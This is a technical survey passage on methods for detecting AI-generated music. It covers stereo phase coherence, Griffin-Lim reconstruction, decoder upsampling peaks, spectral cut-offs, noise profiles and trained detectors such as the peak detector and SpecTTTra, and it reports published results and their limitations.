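Engineers often place an instrument in the stereo image by sending one signal to both channels at different levels, which keeps the channels exactly in phase. Two microphones set apart pick up the same sound at slightly different times. Reverberation reaches the microphones by many routes, so at high frequencies it is nearly unrelated in the two channels. Two separate guitar performances, one on each side, are also nearly unrelated at high frequencies.

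Suppose both channels carry the same sound at equal levels, but the right lags the left by 1 millisecond, as it would if the sound had to travel 34 cm further to reach the right microphone. A 500 Hz tone takes 2 milliseconds per cycle, so the channels are half a cycle apart and the tone cancels in a mono mix. A 1 kHz tone takes 1 millisecond per cycle, so the channels are in phase and the tone keeps its full strength. At 1.5 kHz the tone cancels again. In general, the mono mix keeps a fraction $|\cos(\pi f \tau)|$ of the amplitude at frequency $f$, where $\tau$ is the delay.

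The usual measure of the relation between channels is the squared coherence, which *Channel Decorrelation For Stereo Acoustic Echo Cancellation In High-Quality Audio Communication* (2016) also uses:

$$\gamma^2(f) = \frac{|E[L R^*]|^2}{E|L|^2 \; E|R|^2}$$

$L$ and $R$ are the STFT values of the two channels at frequency $f$, and $E$ is the average over windows. The phase of $LR^*$ is the phase difference between the channels. If that difference is the same in every window, the products add up and the coherence is 1. If the difference varies at random, the products cancel and the coherence approaches 0. When each channel contains a shared signal plus an equally strong signal of its own, the coherence is 0.25.

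In the delay example, the phase difference at 500 Hz is half a cycle in every window, so the coherence is close to 1 even though the mono mix is silent. Coherence shows whether the phase difference is stable, not whether it is zero. A studio correlation meter instead shows how closely the two channels match. *Goniometers are a Powerful Acoustic Feature for Music Information Retrieval Tasks* (2023) describes its scale, on which 1 means identical channels and −1 means exactly opposite ones. The meter would read −1 for the 500 Hz tone and 1 for the 1 kHz tone.

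Generators create stereo in different ways. DAC processes each channel separately, while the 48 kHz Encodec processes both together. Training can also narrow the stereo image. *Mono-to-stereo through parametric stereo generation* (2023) describes a network trained to predict stereo settings by minimising average error. It estimated the coherence between channels well, but its predicted level differences stayed close to zero, because an instrument is as likely to be on the left as on the right and the average of the two is the centre. Generators that sample one outcome instead of averaging should narrow the image less.

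Whether AI-generated songs have unusual stereo coherence is an open question. Liu and colleagues gave their detectors mono excerpts, and Afchar and colleagues trained on mono mixes, so neither study tests this. *VABench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, measures phase coherence in low, middle and high bands, as well as the loss when stereo is mixed down to mono. It uses both to assess quality, not as evidence of origin.

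### Inventing phase from magnitudes

A system that generates only a magnitude spectrogram, as the first Riffusion did, has to get the phases from somewhere. The classic solution is the Griffin-Lim algorithm. It starts with random phases and repeats three steps, which *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) sets out:

1. Combine the target magnitudes with the current phases and apply the inverse STFT to get a waveform.
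2. Take the STFT of that waveform.
3. Keep the new phases, put the target magnitudes back, and return to step 1.

If $|X|$ is the target and $Y_k$ the estimate after $k$ rounds, one round is

$$Y_{k+1} = \mathrm{STFT}\left(\mathrm{iSTFT}\left(|X|\,\frac{Y_k}{|Y_k|}\right)\right)$$

This works because overlapping windows constrain one another, so the magnitudes contain a great deal of information about the phases. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes each round as alternating between two requirements: the magnitudes must match the target, and the STFT must belong to a real waveform. The process converges only to a local minimum, where small changes no longer help but a better solution may exist elsewhere.

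Reconstructing phase is harder when the magnitudes come from a generator because, unlike the exact magnitudes of a recorded sound, they may not match any waveform. According to *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018), the reconstruction algorithm may then never produce good sound, however long it runs.

Phase errors are audible because the inverse STFT adds overlapping pieces of sound. Two equal pieces of a tone add up to 71% of the correct amplitude if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and cancel if they are half a cycle apart. If the mismatch changes from window to window, a steady note flutters. Drum hits blur because a sharp attack needs all its frequencies to line up at one instant, and with the wrong phases its energy spreads across the whole window. Listeners hear extra reverberation and a hollow quality that engineers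 call phasiness.

Afchar and colleagues judged their Griffin-Lim copies the easiest to recognise. Their magnitude network caught 100% of the copies made with 256 frequency bands and 99.8% of those made with 512, so a phase detector isn't necessary to recognise them. But poorly matched phases also change the magnitudes of the final waveform, and the conversion to frequency bands discards detail, so these scores do not measure how much of the evidence came from phase.

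### Decoders that output the waveform

Decoders such as those in Encodec and DAC produce samples directly, so they need no separate step to estimate phase, but the resulting phase may still be inaccurate. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) lists three common sources of phase faults in synthetic speech: formulas that derive the phase from the magnitudes under a simplifying assumption, networks that do not generate phase explicitly, and networks that generate it inaccurately. Waveform decoders are in the second group.

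Wang and colleagues measured phase accuracy by passing real music through several models and comparing the output with the original. For each window, they calculated the phase error at every frequency and measured how closely the errors agreed, giving more weight to strong components. A score of 100% means that all the errors in a window are equal, though not necessarily zero. They did the same for errors in the difference between the left and right channels.

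| Model | Agreement of phase errors within a channel | Agreement of errors in the left–right difference |
|---|---|---|
| Encodec | 89.89% | 89.34% |
| Stable Audio Open | 90.70% | 91.41% |
| DAC | 94.25% | 90.69% |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 96.78% | 96.81% |

These figures come from a public test set, and results on the company's own music were similar. The measurements show that widely used decoders alter phase, both within a channel and between channels. Neither score can test an unknown song, because both require the original recording. Wang and colleagues' model did best because its training penalised phase errors, so any phase trace that a detector relies on could weaken as developers adopt such training.

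### What a phase-only network detects

The best-known evidence for phase as a cue is the experiment in which Afchar and colleagues trained networks on human tracks and their decoded copies. Alongside magnitudes, phases and the waveform, they tested two inputs that combine magnitude and phase:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| STFT magnitude | 99.8% |
| STFT magnitude and phase | 99.7% |
| STFT phase alone | 99.6% |
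| Raw waveform | 95.2% |
| Complex STFT | 92.9% |

The complex STFT contains the same information as the magnitude and phase together, since each can be computed from the other, yet their scores differ by 6.8 points. The waveform also contains all of this information. The ranking therefore reflects how easily a small network can use each format, not how much evidence the format contains.

The 99.6% result shows that phase alone is enough to recognise these decoders, but not that phase offers separate evidence, because upsampling peaks also leave a pattern in the phases. The phase of a constant tone advances by the same amount from each window to the next. In 48 kHz audio with 512 samples between windows, a 6,000 Hz peak advances exactly 64 cycles, so its phase is the same in every window. Encodec's other possible peaks lie at multiples of 150 Hz, and all of them return to the same phase every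 five windows. Wherever the music is quiet at one of these frequencies, the peak determines the phase, and a network can learn the pattern without seeing any magnitudes.

Adding phase to magnitude did not raise the score, possibly because both contain the same traces. But magnitude alone misclassified only 0.2% of cases, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. A better test would use decoders without upsampling peaks, or check whether the magnitude and phase networks fail on the same tracks. Afchar and colleagues did neither, and they used only magnitudes to test whether detection survives editing and transfers between decoders.

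Research on speech gives little reason to expect phase to transfer better than magnitude to new generators. *What Survives the Codec Shift* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) trained the same simple linear classifier on different features and tested it on 190,845 recordings. The equal error rate, at which the false positive and false negative rates are the same, was 26.8% for phase and group-delay features and 27.0% for a standard set of magnitude features. For fake speech from DAC, which was not in the training data, the rates were 34.6% and 34.2%. A stronger classifier might use phase better, and speech at 16 kHz lacks the high frequencies of music.

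*Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) argues that most trained speech detectors respond to traces of the component that produces the waveform. A music detector that uses only phase probably does the same, especially if it was trained on decoded copies.

### Claims about high and low coherence

Two companies that offer detection tools make seemingly contradictory claims about phase that could both be true. TrackVerifier's *How to Tell if a Song is AI Generated* (2026) describes high-frequency phase coherence as "paradoxically low" in AI tracks. AI Music Detector's *How to Detect Suno and Udio AI Music* (2025) says Udio's output has "unusually high phase coherence between harmonically related frequencies". AI Music Detector is referring to the harmonics of a note, and TrackVerifier evidently means something else.

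TrackVerifier does not define its measure, but it says that the left and right channels of AI tracks are nearly identical above 15 kHz. Such channels have a coherence close to 1, so the "low" value cannot refer to the relation between them. It may refer to how phase changes between windows, which is naturally irregular in cymbals and other noisy high-frequency sounds. Neither company gives a formula, a set of test tracks or an error rate, so their claims remain unverified.

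The Udio claim has little independent support. It matches the direction of the 2019 speech result, but a detector using the bispectral features that Liu and colleagues tested, which are sensitive to this kind of regularity, missed 40.7% of Udio's ten-second clips.

Research papers can also overstate the case for phase. Liu and colleagues list "phase incoherence" among the known signs of AI-generated music, citing only the paper in which Afchar and colleagues compared the five inputs. That paper reports classifier accuracy and mentions audible phase errors in Griffin-Lim copies, but it contains no measurement of coherence.

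A difference measured in one dataset may not hold in another. In *Audio Deepfake Detection Using Temporal Coherence Analysis*, Norman and Barrington (2026) studied how similar the segments of a recording are to one another, which is a different kind of coherence from phase coherence. Of their 29 statistical features, 21 reversed direction between the training data and recordings found in the wild. A rule that AI tracks are always "higher" or "lower" on some measure therefore needs testing on new material before anyone relies on it.

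### Human recordings with unusual phase

Electronic production can create the regularity that AI Music Detector attributes to Udio. A software synthesiser can start every harmonic at a fixed phase and hold it there, without room acoustics or a vibrating string to disturb it. A producer who triggers the same drum sample throughout a song also repeats its phase pattern at every hit.

Mono recordings have identical channels, so their coherence is 1 wherever there is sound. They include many older records, as well as modern tracks mixed to mono.

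Compression can change how the left and right channels of any song relate. In joint stereo, an MP3 encoder may store the sum and difference of the channels and use few bits for the difference, or keep a single high-frequency signal with separate levels for left and right. Both methods can make the high frequencies nearly mono. Parametric stereo stores only one channel and a few numbers describing the level differences and coherence, which the player uses to build an approximate second channel. A low-bitrate copy of a human recording can therefore have the near-identical high frequencies in both channels that TrackVerifier associates with AI. The company warns that low-bitrate MP3s may be hard to analyse.

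## Noise, bandwidth and hand-set rules

Compression also disturbs two simpler cues, the background noise in a recording and the highest frequency it reaches. Anyone can measure both with free software and no training data, so it is tempting to base rules for spotting AI music on them.

### Noise profiles

Besides the music, a microphone recording contains ventilation noise and echoes from the room, hiss from the microphone, preamplifier and sometimes tape, and hum from electrical wiring at 50 or 60 Hz and its multiples. This mixture is the recording's noise profile. It is easiest to measure in pauses and at high frequencies, where the instruments contribute little, and it usually stays much the same throughout a take.

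Neural decoders learn from recordings that contain room and microphone noise, though they generate audio without a room or microphone. Hiss takes many bits to store because one sample doesn't help predict the next, so a codec working with few bits cannot preserve it exactly. The decoder produces substitute hiss, along with the constant tones that Pons and colleagues heard in silent passages.

In *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect* (2026), the composer and independent researcher Daniel Bordovský passed a human recording through Encodec and compared spectrograms of the original and the copy. The upper frequencies looked grainier and more uniform in the copy, but he judged this by eye, on one track. He had also trained two classifiers, one on AI-generated and human music and the other on Encodec copies, and they labelled the copy as AI with scores of 97.7% and 99.8%. Encodec had clearly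 left traces that both classifiers could detect, but the test does not show whether the change in texture was one of them.

The background of a recording can be more useful than the voice for detecting fake speech. Xu and colleagues removed the voice from recordings and gave a simple classifier only statistics of what remained. Of the 12 kinds of input they compared, this one worked best on fake speech from a codec that was not in the training data. It also revealed the least about which system had made the speech, which suggests that the evidence was less specific to particular generators.

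*ArtifactNet* (Oh, 2026) measured something close to a noise profile for music, using the sound left over when software separates a song into its instruments and voice. In 50 AI-generated tracks, 95% of the energy in this residue lay below 291 Hz on average. In 44 human tracks the average was 1,996 Hz, and no track had a figure below 800 Hz. Hiss, breath and room sound would push the human figure up, although Oh attributes the difference to detail that neural codecs lose when they round audio to codes.

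Ordinary processing can also narrow the residue, and Oh names low-pass filtering and heavy mastering as possible causes. The human tracks came mostly from lossless and 320 kbps files, so the comparison offers little evidence about low-quality copies. An early version of Oh's classifier, trained on such residues, flagged 98.7% of human-made MP3s as AI-generated. After training on compressed copies as well, the classifier still flagged 8.0% of 1,350 MP3s from the FMA collection.

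A clean background is not evidence of AI. A producer who uses only software synthesisers records no room noise, and engineers routinely silence the gaps in a vocal track. Conversely, a generator can imitate tape hiss or vinyl crackle because its training music contains them. Bordovský, in *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN* (2026), expects generators to get better at reproducing microphone noise and room tone.

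### Where the spectrum stops

Lossy encoders discard what listeners are least likely to miss, often starting with the highest frequencies. At 128 kbps, an MP3 encoder typically removes everything above about 16 kHz, which leaves a sharp edge in the spectrum. Converting the MP3 to a WAV file does not restore the lost frequencies. An abrupt cut-off near 16 kHz may therefore show only that someone once stored the track as an MP3. It could also come from a generator such as MusicGen, whose output is sampled at 32 kHz and so cannot contain frequencies above 16 kHz.

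Developers of music generators look for these edges when they clean their own training data. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) notes that music collections often contain "lossless" files made from MP3s and upsampled files whose high-frequency band is empty. Its test averages the spectra of five windows spread across the track, skips near-silent parts and finds the highest frequency that rises above the noise. It then measures how far the level drops above that frequency. A drop of at least 40 dB counts as a hard cut-off, and one of at least 20 dB as suspicious.

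The test also divides the cut-off frequency by the highest frequency the file could hold. For a cut-off of 16 kHz in a 44.1 kHz file, the ratio is 16/22.05, or 0.73. A file fails only if the cut-off is both low enough and steep enough. The rule is sensible for finding degraded files, but as an AI detector it would flag the degraded human recordings it was designed to find.

Bordovský compared 39 solo piano tracks from Suno v5.5 with 42 human piano recordings. The spectra of the generated tracks cut off abruptly near 18 kHz, while those of the human recordings reached 20 to 22 kHz. He stored both sets as high-bitrate MP3s, which rules out his own files as the cause, and concluded that the cut-off belonged to the generated signal. However, Suno may have compressed the audio before he downloaded it. He argues that a detector should not rely on accidents of data collection, including a generator's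 mastering and compression history.

The generated tracks were also louder and more uniform in loudness. Bordovský therefore limited both sets to 16 kHz and matched their loudness. The AI tracks were still less bright, with 99.5% of their energy below 8.31 kHz on average, compared with 10.41 kHz for the human tracks. Suno may reproduce the bright attack of piano hammers poorly, or the human recordings may have brighter mastering. He proposed testing the classifier on human piano music from an independent source but did not do so.

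### Spectral flatness

Spectral flatness measures how evenly energy is spread across frequencies. It is the geometric mean of the power values in a spectrum divided by their arithmetic mean:

$$\text{flatness} = \frac{\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}}{\frac{1}{n}\left(p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n\right)}$$

Spectral flatness is the geometric mean of the powers in a set of frequency bands divided by their average. If four bands have powers 8, 2, 1 and 1, their geometric mean is the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and their average is 3, so the flatness is 2/3. Four equal powers give 1, the value for ideal white noise, and a pure tone gives a value near 0.

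Spectral flatness is very sensitive to empty bands. Suppose the same four bands make up the lower half of a spectrum, and an encoder has reduced four higher bands to a power of 0.0001 each, which barely changes how the music sounds. The geometric mean of all eight bands is now 0.014 and the arithmetic mean is 1.5, so the flatness drops from 0.67 to 0.009.

A threshold on flatness would mostly separate tracks by instrument and file quality, although AI Music Detector, a public detection tool, presents flatness as a measure that "reveals AI music". Human music alone covers most of the flatness scale, from a solo flute, which is close to a pure tone, to cymbals and distorted guitars, which are close to noise.

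### Testing a rule without training

A hand-set rule flags every track whose score on some measure falls on one side of a threshold. It is appealing because it needs no training examples and anyone can check how it works. If the measure's AUC is low, moving the threshold will not help.

In *Generalising AI-Music Detection* (2026), Bordovský tested two rules meant to catch upsampling peaks from any generator. He used 64 tracks from seven generators, about eight to ten from each, and 60 human tracks.

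He used a "comb strength" score to look for evenly spaced peaks at any spacing. He slid each track's spectral fingerprint along a copy of itself, and the score was the strength of the best match at any shift. Peaks 150 Hz apart, for example, line up again after a shift of 150 Hz.

The AUC was 0.37, worse than guessing, because human music scored higher on average than AI music (0.344 against 0.308). Harmonics are evenly spaced, like the faint peaks from a decoder. A 220 Hz note has overtones at 440, 660 and 880 Hz, so its spectrum matches itself after a shift of 220 Hz, much more strongly than the decoder peaks do. Reversing the rule would raise the AUC to 0.63, but the rule would then flag tracks for having few sustained notes.

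This failure also limits the "spectrum of the spectrum", a second Fourier transform that Liu and colleagues used to show upsampling peaks in a clip from JASCO. Peaks 50 Hz apart appear in it as a spike at 1/50 of a second, or 20 milliseconds, with further spikes at multiples of that time. Matching a spectrum against shifted copies of itself is equivalent to taking its Fourier transform, squaring the magnitudes and transforming back. The two methods therefore use the same information, and a sustained note can produce spikes in both. Speech researchers use a closely related method, the cepstrum, to measure the pitch of a voice.

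The exact spacing could help separate decoders from instruments. The nearest note to 50 Hz in standard tuning is a low G at 49 Hz, and a long enough spectrum can distinguish the two. Such a rule would need a list of decoder frame rates, which commercial companies do not publish. Liu and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic tool and do not report error rates for it.

### Tones that stay in place

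Bordovský's other measure used the fact that melodies move and upsampling peaks do not. For each frequency, he took a low percentile of the energy over time, which is roughly the level present in nearly every window. He then removed the smooth baseline and scored the narrow lines that remained between 10 and 18 kHz. The AUC rose to 0.68, but the average scores varied widely between generators:

| Source | Average score for fixed lines | Difference from human music |
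|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 4.20 | +2.64 |
| MusicGen | 3.36 | +1.80 |
| Stable Audio | 2.18 | +0.62 |
| Riffusion | 2.16 | +0.60 |
| Mustango | 2.13 | +0.57 |
| Suno | 1.61 | +0.05 |
| Human music | 1.56 | 0 |
| Udio | 0.80 | −0.76 |

The rule worked well on AudioLDM and MusicGen, but it could not distinguish Suno from human music and ranked Udio as more human than the human tracks. The averages are rough because there were so few tracks per generator.

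The choice of data may also have affected the scores. The generated files were lossless, while part of the human music came from FMA, which distributes MP3s. Compression can briefly empty frequency bands, and a measure of the energy present in nearly every window is sensitive to these gaps. Bordovský chose the 10–18 kHz band to stay below the cut-offs in both sets, but MusicGen's output ends at 16 kHz, so some of its high score may come from that cut-off.

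Human recordings can contain fixed tones as well. Mains hum in Europe has lines every 50 Hz, mostly at low frequencies, and MusicGen's possible peaks have the same spacing. Studio microphones could also pick up the whistle of old television sets and monitors at about 15.6 or 15.7 kHz, which is inside the band that Bordovský scored.

### Why trained weights find Suno's peaks

In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, the peak detector, which learns a weight for each frequency, reached an AUC of 1.000 on Suno v3.5, Suno v5 and one version of Udio. Bordovský concluded that Suno and Udio suppress the peaks too well for a simple measure to detect them. The peaks are evidently there, so the difference must lie in how the two methods measure them.

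One reason is the frequency range. For Suno v3.5 and Udio, the peak detector used only frequencies between 1 and 7 kHz, far below the band that Bordovský scored. His Suno tracks came from the AIME dataset, whose Suno versions Oh lists as 3 and 3.5, so his rule may have missed peaks that were clear at lower frequencies. One of the distinct peaks in Suno v5 lies near 8 kHz, also outside his band.

The other reason is that training reveals where the peaks are. Suppose a decoder raises 20 of the 2,972 frequency steps between 10 and 18 kHz (the number given by a 16,384-sample window at 44.1 kHz). Each is raised by one standard deviation of the random variation at a single step, and the variations are independent. In units of that standard deviation, adding up all 2,972 steps gives a total shift of 20 against random variation of $\sqrt{2972} \approx 54.5$, for an AUC of about 0.60. Adding up only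 the 20 raised steps gives the same shift against random variation of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, for an AUC above 0.999.

A trained classifier can approach the better result because it gives positive weights to the frequencies with peaks and low or negative weights elsewhere. This is also its weakness, because the peak positions it learns are specific to particular decoders. Bordovský saw the same problem when he averaged several generators, whose peaks fell at different frequencies and blurred together. He wanted a rule that would work without knowing the peak positions, and this made the rule much less sensitive.

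### Removing one frequency band at a time

Liu and colleagues tested which frequencies trained detectors depend on by filtering out one band at a time and counting how many more AI tracks each detector missed. They used seven neural networks, five that take spectrograms and two that take waveforms, and music from four generators. The Suno and Udio tracks had vocals, while those from MusicGen and Stable Audio Open were instrumental. These are the bands they name as most important:

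| Detector | Vocal tracks | Instrumental tracks |
|---|---|---|
| SpecTTTra | 2.4–4, 5.6–7.2 and 8–12 kHz | 0–0.8 kHz |
| ResNet18 | 5.6–7.2 kHz | 12–18 kHz |
| ConvNeXt and ViT | around 8–12 kHz | none named |
| AST | none named | 12–18 kHz |

The two waveform networks, M5 and RawNet2, depended more on low frequencies. All seven networks learned from the same music, so the differences must come from their design and training. A band that matters to one detector may therefore not be where AI music differs most from human music.

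Liu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a spectrogram most influenced the ResNet18 network. For a vocal track by Udio, the most influential parts were mostly between 5 and 8 kHz, which includes vocal overtones and the hiss of "s" and "sh". For an instrumental track by Stable Audio Open, they were between 12 and 18 kHz, where cymbals and other metal percussion have energy. Liu and colleagues suggest that generators reproduce these sounds imperfectly.

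Another possible explanation is that the networks learned where the spectrum ends as well as how the music sounds. Liu and colleagues took their Suno and Udio tracks from the dataset published with *SONICS* (2024), and *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* gives that dataset's sampling rate as 16 kHz. Such files stop at 8 kHz, the top of the range that mattered for vocals. MusicGen's output stops at 16 kHz, inside the range that mattered for instrumentals.

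That explanation does not fit every result. If the vocal tracks stop at 8 kHz, filtering out 8–12 kHz should remove almost nothing, yet it hurt three of the detectors. The filter's gradual edge may have reached below 8 kHz, or the researchers may have had copies with a wider range. They also measured only how many AI tracks the detectors missed. A spectrum with a missing band looks unlike anything in the training data, so a network might change its answer because of the gap itself. Filtering human tracks the same way would have helped to check this.

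### Musical and vocal signs

Liu and colleagues also list signs that a musician could notice, supported mostly by examples. They used software to extract the chords of 30 rock tracks by Suno and Udio and found that most departed from the genre's usual patterns, for instance by jumping from D major to E-flat major in a passage in C-sharp minor. But chord-recognition software makes mistakes, and they report no matching count for human rock, which also breaks those patterns. They also show piano passages with more than ten simultaneous notes and guitar parts outside the range E2 to E6. In the vocals, they describe syllables that fit the rhythm but form no words, distorted pronunciation and exaggerated hiss on "s" sounds. They do not measure how often any of these piano, guitar or vocal signs occur. Human producers can create such piano and guitar parts by layering recordings or programming a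 software instrument, and human singers also use invented syllables, as in scat.

Melody has been studied even less. *From Audio Deepfake Detection to AI-Generated Music Detection* (2024) mentions early signs that generated melodies differ from human ones in their intervals and long-range development, but found no study dedicated to detecting generated music by its melody. Han and colleagues tested musical features more thoroughly by building a trained detector.

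How well people can hear such signs depends on the generator. For *SONICS*, three listeners judged 520 clips of 25 seconds each. They identified 82% of the clips from Suno v3.5 as AI-generated, as its vocals often sounded mechanical, but only 23% of those from an early version of Udio.

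## Detectors trained on examples

Most published detectors learn from examples instead of following hand-set rules. A researcher collects tracks labelled as human-made or AI-generated, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance what distinguishes the two groups, but the algorithm will use any difference between them, including differences unrelated to generation.

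### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a difference between the human and AI-generated training tracks that has nothing to do with how they were made. Suppose that 80% of the human tracks in a collection are classical, but 10% of the AI-generated ones. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that labels all classical music as human and everything else as AI is right 85% of the time. Its test score will look just as good, because researchers usually draw the test tracks from the same collection. On a platform where human and AI uploads have the same mix of genres, it would do no better than guessing.

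Detectors can also use differences in file format, or even in silence, as shortcuts. Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) note in *Echoes* that in some speech collections, the real and fake recordings differ in the silence at the start, and detectors pick up on it.

### Training on copies

Reconstruction training removes most shortcuts, because the AI examples are decoded copies of the human ones. Afchar and colleagues made nine copies of each of their FMA tracks, using three bitrates of Encodec, three of DAC, two versions of a Griffin-Lim pipeline, and the decoder of Musika, an open music generator. They kept each track and its copies together in the training, validation or test set, so the network could not do well on the test by remembering songs.

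The network takes the STFT magnitudes of 0.8 seconds of music (128 time frames) and passes them through six convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input to find local patterns, and a pooling step then halves the resolution, so later layers respond to larger patterns. The number of filters doubles with each layer, from 16 to 512. Two final layers turn the averaged result into a decision. Changing the architecture made little difference.

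With nine copies for every original, a network could be right 90% of the time by labelling every track "AI". Afchar and colleagues therefore drew a human track half the time and one of the nine copies the other half. They also varied the volume and the mono mix at random, and removed frequencies above 16 kHz so that the network could not rely on traces of MP3 conversion.

The network's overall accuracy was 99.8%, with small differences between decoders. It detected every Encodec copy at 3 and 6 kbps and 99.7% of them at 24 kbps. Its lowest score was 99.3%, for DAC at its highest bitrate. Lower scores at higher bitrates are expected, because a decoder that receives more data can rebuild the music more accurately.

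The network's 99.9% score on MusicGen is less precise than a score from 2,500 independent snippets would be, because the snippets came from only 50 tracks. All of them were AI-generated, so a network that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In the main test, however, the network correctly passed 99.7% of the human tracks, so it does not flag everything.

Originals and copies probably still differ in how many times they were compressed. FMA distributes MP3s, so saving a copy as an MP3 compresses the music a second time, and a network could learn to recognise this. The MusicGen result suggests that double compression was not the main cue, because those tracks did not start out as FMA files.

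### Matched songs and human-only training

A detector trained on copies passed through a decoder can learn only the traces the decoder leaves, not the composition or singing in generated songs. Pascu and colleagues instead used complete generated songs and matched them to human ones. They had a language model describe 300 FMA tracks from their titles and genres, then gave the descriptions to 12 music generators. Five of the generators also accepted the original recording as a reference. The resulting dataset, Echoes, has 4,468 AI tracks.

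To compare datasets, researchers trained the same simple classifier on each. Wav2Vec2, a large speech network, first turned every ten seconds of audio into an embedding, a list of 1,920 numbers that summarises the sound. Logistic regression then separated the embeddings of human and AI tracks. The equal error rate was 15.3% on Echoes, 9.9% and 9.2% on two other datasets, and 4.8% on SONICS, the collection of Suno and Udio songs.

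Pascu and colleagues interpret the higher error rate as a sign of fewer shortcuts. That is plausible, but SONICS should also be easier because it has 36 times as many hours of audio and covers only two companies' generators. In a cleaner comparison within Echoes, the average error rate for the five generators that accepted reference audio was 12.1% when they received only text and 14.2% when they also received the human recording. Detection became harder for all five, so matching the human recording more closely removes something the classifier was using.

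Another approach is to use no AI examples at all. Han, Wang and Gui (2026), in *MusicDET*, trained a normalising flow on human music alone. This type of network converts each spectrogram $x$ into a new set of numbers $f(x)$ through steps that it can reverse exactly, and training makes the converted human tracks cluster around a centre in a bell curve. The likelihood of a track is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

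The first term measures how close the converted track lies to the centre, and the second corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around it. The detector flags tracks with low likelihood. It cannot come to rely on one generator's traces, but shortcuts can still affect it, because a human recording in an unfamiliar style or file format may also have a low likelihood.

### The peak detector

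The peak detector looks only for the narrow, fixed peaks that transposed convolutions leave in the spectrum. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* summarises the algorithm in four steps:

1. Compute the STFT of the track and average the magnitudes over time, which leaves one value per frequency.
2. Estimate a smooth baseline from the local minima along the frequency axis and subtract it. The result is the spectral fingerprint.
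3. Keep only the band from 5 to 16 kHz. Melody dominates at lower frequencies, and MP3 encoders often cut off higher ones.
4. Apply logistic regression, which multiplies each value $x_i$ in the fingerprint by a learned weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant $b$ and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n)}}$$

Suppose the average levels at five neighbouring frequencies are 31, 30, 34, 29 and 28 dB. Subtracting from each value the lowest level among itself and its immediate neighbours gives 1, 0, 5, 1 and 0, which removes most of the downward slope and makes the bump in the middle stand out. If the middle frequency has a weight of 0.8, the others have −0.3 and $b$ is −2, the sum is $-2 + 4 - 0.6 = 1.4$, which gives a probability of 0.80 that the track is AI-generated. The same bump one step to the right would have a negative weight and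 count as evidence of human music.

The detector has one weight per frequency step, plus a constant. A window of 16,384 samples at 44.1 kHz gives steps 2.7 Hz apart, so there are about 4,090 steps between 5 and 16 kHz. Anyone can plot the weights and see which frequencies led to a decision, which helps when a musician disputes a result.

In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, the Deezer researchers compared the peak detector with their earlier six-layer network on copies of FMA tracks. They used each codec's highest bitrate, the hardest setting to detect:

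| Tracks | Peak detector, correct | Six-layer network, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 99.87% | 99.7% |
| DAC copies | 99.68% | 99.3% |
| Encodec copies | 99.81% | 99.7% |
| Musika copies | 99.97% | 100.0% |

The peaks alone are therefore enough to detect these decoders almost perfectly. The linear peak detector averages over a track, while the network's input is only 0.8 seconds long, so the table does not show that the linear method is better.

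### SONICS and the case for longer excerpts

*SONICS* introduces a dataset of 97,164 songs, 4,751 hours in total. It includes 49,074 songs generated for it with Suno and Udio, and 48,090 human songs from YouTube by 9,096 artists.

Most of the AI songs imitate particular human songs. The team used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts audio, to describe the style of real songs, and gave these descriptions to the generators. For 40,769 songs, GPT-4o wrote new lyrics based on features of real ones. Another 6,132 songs reuse real lyrics, and Suno generated all of these because Udio would not generate songs from real lyrics. Only 2,173 have invented lyrics and an invented style. The generators produced two songs from each set of instructions, and the team put both in the same set, either training or test.

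SONICS controls for file format less well. The human songs came from YouTube and the AI songs from the services that made them, so their compression histories differ. The team resampled all the songs to 16 kHz before training, which removes all content above 8 kHz, including the usual MP3 cut-offs, but other traces of compression may survive.

SpecTTTra, the team's detector, takes up to 120 seconds of music. The argument for long excerpts is that songs repeat verses and rhythms over minutes, and a five-second clip cannot contain this repetition. But long excerpts require much more computation. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens and compares every token with every other in a step called attention, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens.

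The vision transformer (ViT), designed for images, cuts a spectrogram into small squares. SpecTTTra cuts one copy of the spectrogram into time slices, each containing all frequencies for a moment, and another copy into frequency slices, each following one band through the whole excerpt. For a spectrogram with $F$ frequency bands and $T$ time frames, the numbers of tokens are

$$N_{\text{ViT}} = \frac{F}{p} \cdot \frac{T}{p}, \qquad N_{\text{SpecTTTra}} = \frac{F}{f} + \frac{T}{t}$$

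where $p$ is the side of a square, $f$ the height of a frequency slice and $t$ the width of a time slice. A 120-second excerpt has 128 bands and 3,744 frames. With squares of 16 by 16, ViT needs $8 \times 234 = 1{,}872$ tokens. The most accurate version of SpecTTTra, called α, uses slices of one band and three frames and needs $128 + 1{,}248 = 1{,}376$. The fastest version, γ, uses larger slices and needs about 560, which cuts the number of comparisons by 91%.

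Both kinds of slice contribute. At 120 seconds, F1 was 0.91 with time slices alone, 0.92 with frequency slices alone and 0.97 with both. Longer excerpts helped every network that the team tested:

| Network | F1, 5-second excerpts | F1, 120-second excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT (mixed) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| SpecTTTra-α (transformer) | 0.80 | 0.97 |

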